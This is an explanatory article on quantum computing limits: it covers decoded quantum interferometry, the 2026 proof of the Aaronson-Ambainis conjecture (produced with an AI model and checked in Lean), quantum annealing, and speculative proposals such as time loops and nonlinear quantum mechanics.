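Decoded quantum interferometry is a quantum method for optimisation, which has more to do with planning and design than factoring does. Stephen Jordan, who also designed the low-energy quantum machine, published it with colleagues in 2024. Their best example uses polynomials in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p. For each of the p − 1 possible inputs, about half of all outputs are allowed. The task is to choose the polynomial's coefficients so that as many inputs as possible give an allowed output. If p is 1,009 and the polynomial has 100 coefficients, there are about 10^300 candidates.

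A simple classical method picks 100 inputs and finds a polynomial with allowed outputs for all of them. That takes care of about 10 per cent of the inputs. Chance takes care of half the rest, for a total of 55 per cent. The quantum method reaches about 72 per cent:

1. The aim is a combination of all the polynomials in which those with more allowed outputs have larger amplitudes. Such a combination is a sum of simple wave patterns.
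2. The computer prepares these waves, but each one comes with a record of the inputs it was built from. The waves can't interfere properly while the record exists.
3. To erase the record, the computer has to work it out from the wave alone. This is the same task as finding the errors in a damaged message. For this problem, the message is in a Reed–Solomon code, the kind that protects data on compact discs, and fast ways to correct it are well known.
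4. A quantum Fourier transform then makes the waves interfere, and a measurement is likely to produce a good polynomial.

Jordan and colleagues knew of no fast classical method that came close to this result. On other problems, the advantage has been harder to find. In 2025 Ojas Parekh studied the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. He found that whenever the quantum method has a useful guarantee, an ordinary computer can solve the problem exactly in polynomial time. The same year, Eric Anschuetz, David Gamarnik and Jonathan Lu found evidence that the method has no advantage on typical random versions of a problem similar to satisfiability. A classical algorithm did better in their tests.

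### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

These examples suggest that a large quantum speed-up needs structure. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that would make part of this idea precise. It concerns the number of bits a program has to look up in a long input. Suppose a quantum program answers a yes/no question after T look-ups. If the conjecture is true, then for most inputs an ordinary program can estimate the quantum program's chance of answering yes with a number of look-ups polynomial in T.

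The argument depends on how much each bit matters. The quantum program's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average square of the change in this chance when the bit flips. The conjecture is that some bit always has a fairly large influence, unless the chance is almost the same for every input. An ordinary program can then proceed like this:

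1. Calculate which bit has the most influence. This requires no look-ups.
2. Look up that bit and put its value into the polynomial.
3. Repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter, and give the average value of the polynomial as the estimate.

This doesn't contradict Grover's result, because the claim is only about most inputs. Suppose the question is whether any of a million bits is a 1. In a random input, about half the bits are 1, so an ordinary program usually finds one within a few look-ups. Grover's algorithm has an advantage only when there are very few 1s, and such inputs are extremely rare.

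On 6 November 2026, Turturean (2026) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that the conjecture is true. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the mathematics, working in a research system that Turturean had built at the start-up Physical Superintelligence.

The proof's central step uses certificates, which are sets of bits that are enough to determine the answer. For example, if three people vote and the majority wins, any two matching votes are a certificate. If every certificate is small, the proof's inequality implies that some bit is influential. With three voters, it implies that at least one vote changes the result in at least a quarter of all cases, and the true figure is half. The full proof needs a more general kind of certificate, in which a bit can count as a fraction of a bit.

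*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) gives specialists a shorter account of the argument. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) use a different method in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on the problem for four months with ChatGPT's help and lacked only an inequality like Turturean's. Their paper takes a special case of Turturean's inequality and proves that case again from scratch.

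A computer has checked Turturean's proof in Lean. Two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof, but believed it because Lean had checked it and experts had gone through it. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* noted that the paper had not yet passed standard peer review. According to *Искусственный интеллект решил 18-летнюю проблему квантовых вычислений* (2026), reviewers still needed to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. The result is very likely correct, given the computer check, an account by outside experts and a second proof.

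Turturean's bound has limited practical meaning, partly because a polynomial bound can still be very large. Suppose a quantum program makes 100 look-ups, and an ordinary program has to estimate the quantum program's chance of answering yes to within 0.1 on 90 per cent of inputs. The bound allows the ordinary program about 7 × 10^42 look-ups, more than any real input has bits. Huffstutler and colleagues prove a much better bound for a closely related task, which grows as the sixth power of the number of look-ups the quantum program makes.

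The result also doesn't rule out the known large speed-ups, including Shor's algorithm, because the repeating patterns it relies on are extremely rare among all possible inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover searches that have to produce a solution instead of a yes or no. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry described one such search, in which the input is completely random and a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer look-ups than a classical one. Its solutions are easy to check, as in NP. The structure comes from the question, which asks for a word from an error-correcting code such that all of the word's symbols pass random tests.

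### Proposals that go beyond ordinary quantum computing

Aaronson's 2005 survey also covers stranger ways to solve NP-complete problems. Soap films, one of these, fail because they get stuck in arrangements that are good but not the best. In 2001 Edward Farhi and colleagues hoped to avoid this with a quantum method now closely associated with quantum annealing. It starts with a system whose lowest-energy state is easy to prepare, then slowly changes the forces until the lowest-energy state encodes the solution. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its lowest-energy state throughout.

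The change must be slower when the gap between the lowest energy level and the next is smaller. Early simulations looked promising, but they only covered problems with at most about 20 variables. Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Vazirani then constructed 3-SAT formulas for which the gap becomes exponentially small, so the method takes exponential time. These formulas have a false solution that meets most of the conditions and attracts the system from almost everywhere. In other cases, the system can tunnel through a barrier that traps simulated annealing, but Aaronson notes that other classical algorithms solve those cases easily. The company D-Wave sells machines based on quantum annealing. When Troels Rønnow and colleagues tested one with 503 qubits in 2014, they found no evidence of a speed-up on random problems.

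Another proposal is to use relativistic time dilation to shorten the wait for the user. A traveller could leave a computer running on Earth, fly at almost the speed of light and return when the answer was ready. If the computer had to check every plan made up of 300 yes/no choices, at a billion billion plans per second, each kilogram of the ship would need about 5.8 × 10^80 joules for the traveller to age only ten years. That is roughly seven trillion times Lloyd's estimate of the universe's total energy.

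Some theories give quantum particles definite positions that nobody can observe. Even someone who could see the whole history of these hidden positions would need about N^(1/3) tests to search N candidates. For 300 yes-or-no choices, that is about 10^30 tests.

A small change to quantum mechanics would have a much larger effect. The equations of quantum mechanics are linear, so a solution's amplitude can't suddenly outgrow all the others. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that adding a nonlinear term could make NP-complete problems easy. A quantum computer would test all the candidates at once and store the result in a single qubit. For a problem with 300 variables, the qubit's states for one solution and for none would differ by an angle of only about 2^(-300). Linear operations can't increase this angle, but a nonlinear one could double it each time, so about 300 repetitions would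 make the difference easy to measure.

Nobody has found any sign of such a term in nature, and most versions would allow signals to travel faster than light. The computer would also amplify its own errors, and Aaronson wasn't convinced that the method could work if the computer made any.

Time travel would be at least as powerful. In 1991 David Deutsch proposed that if a loop in time existed, nature would avoid paradoxes by making whatever enters the loop have the same probabilities as whatever comes out. A computer could use this rule as follows:

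1. Take the candidate that comes out of the loop and test it.
2. If it is a solution, send it back unchanged.
3. If it isn't, send back the next candidate on the list, returning to the first after the last.

If there is a solution, each wrong candidate keeps moving along the list until it reaches one, and solutions never change. The probabilities can therefore match only if a solution comes out every time. If there is no solution, a random candidate comes out and fails the test, which shows that none exists. The machine produces the answer without any part of it having searched. But there is no evidence that such loops exist, and they would conflict with well-tested principles, including the uncertainty principle.

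The last proposal, called postselection, is to guess a candidate at random and keep only the cases in which the guess is right. Aaronson describes a version in which the experimenter dies after a wrong guess, so a surviving experimenter must have found a solution. With 300 choices and one solution, however, the chance of surviving is about one in 2 × 10^90. The experimenter could instead discard wrong guesses and try again, but this would take about that many attempts on average, as in any other random search.
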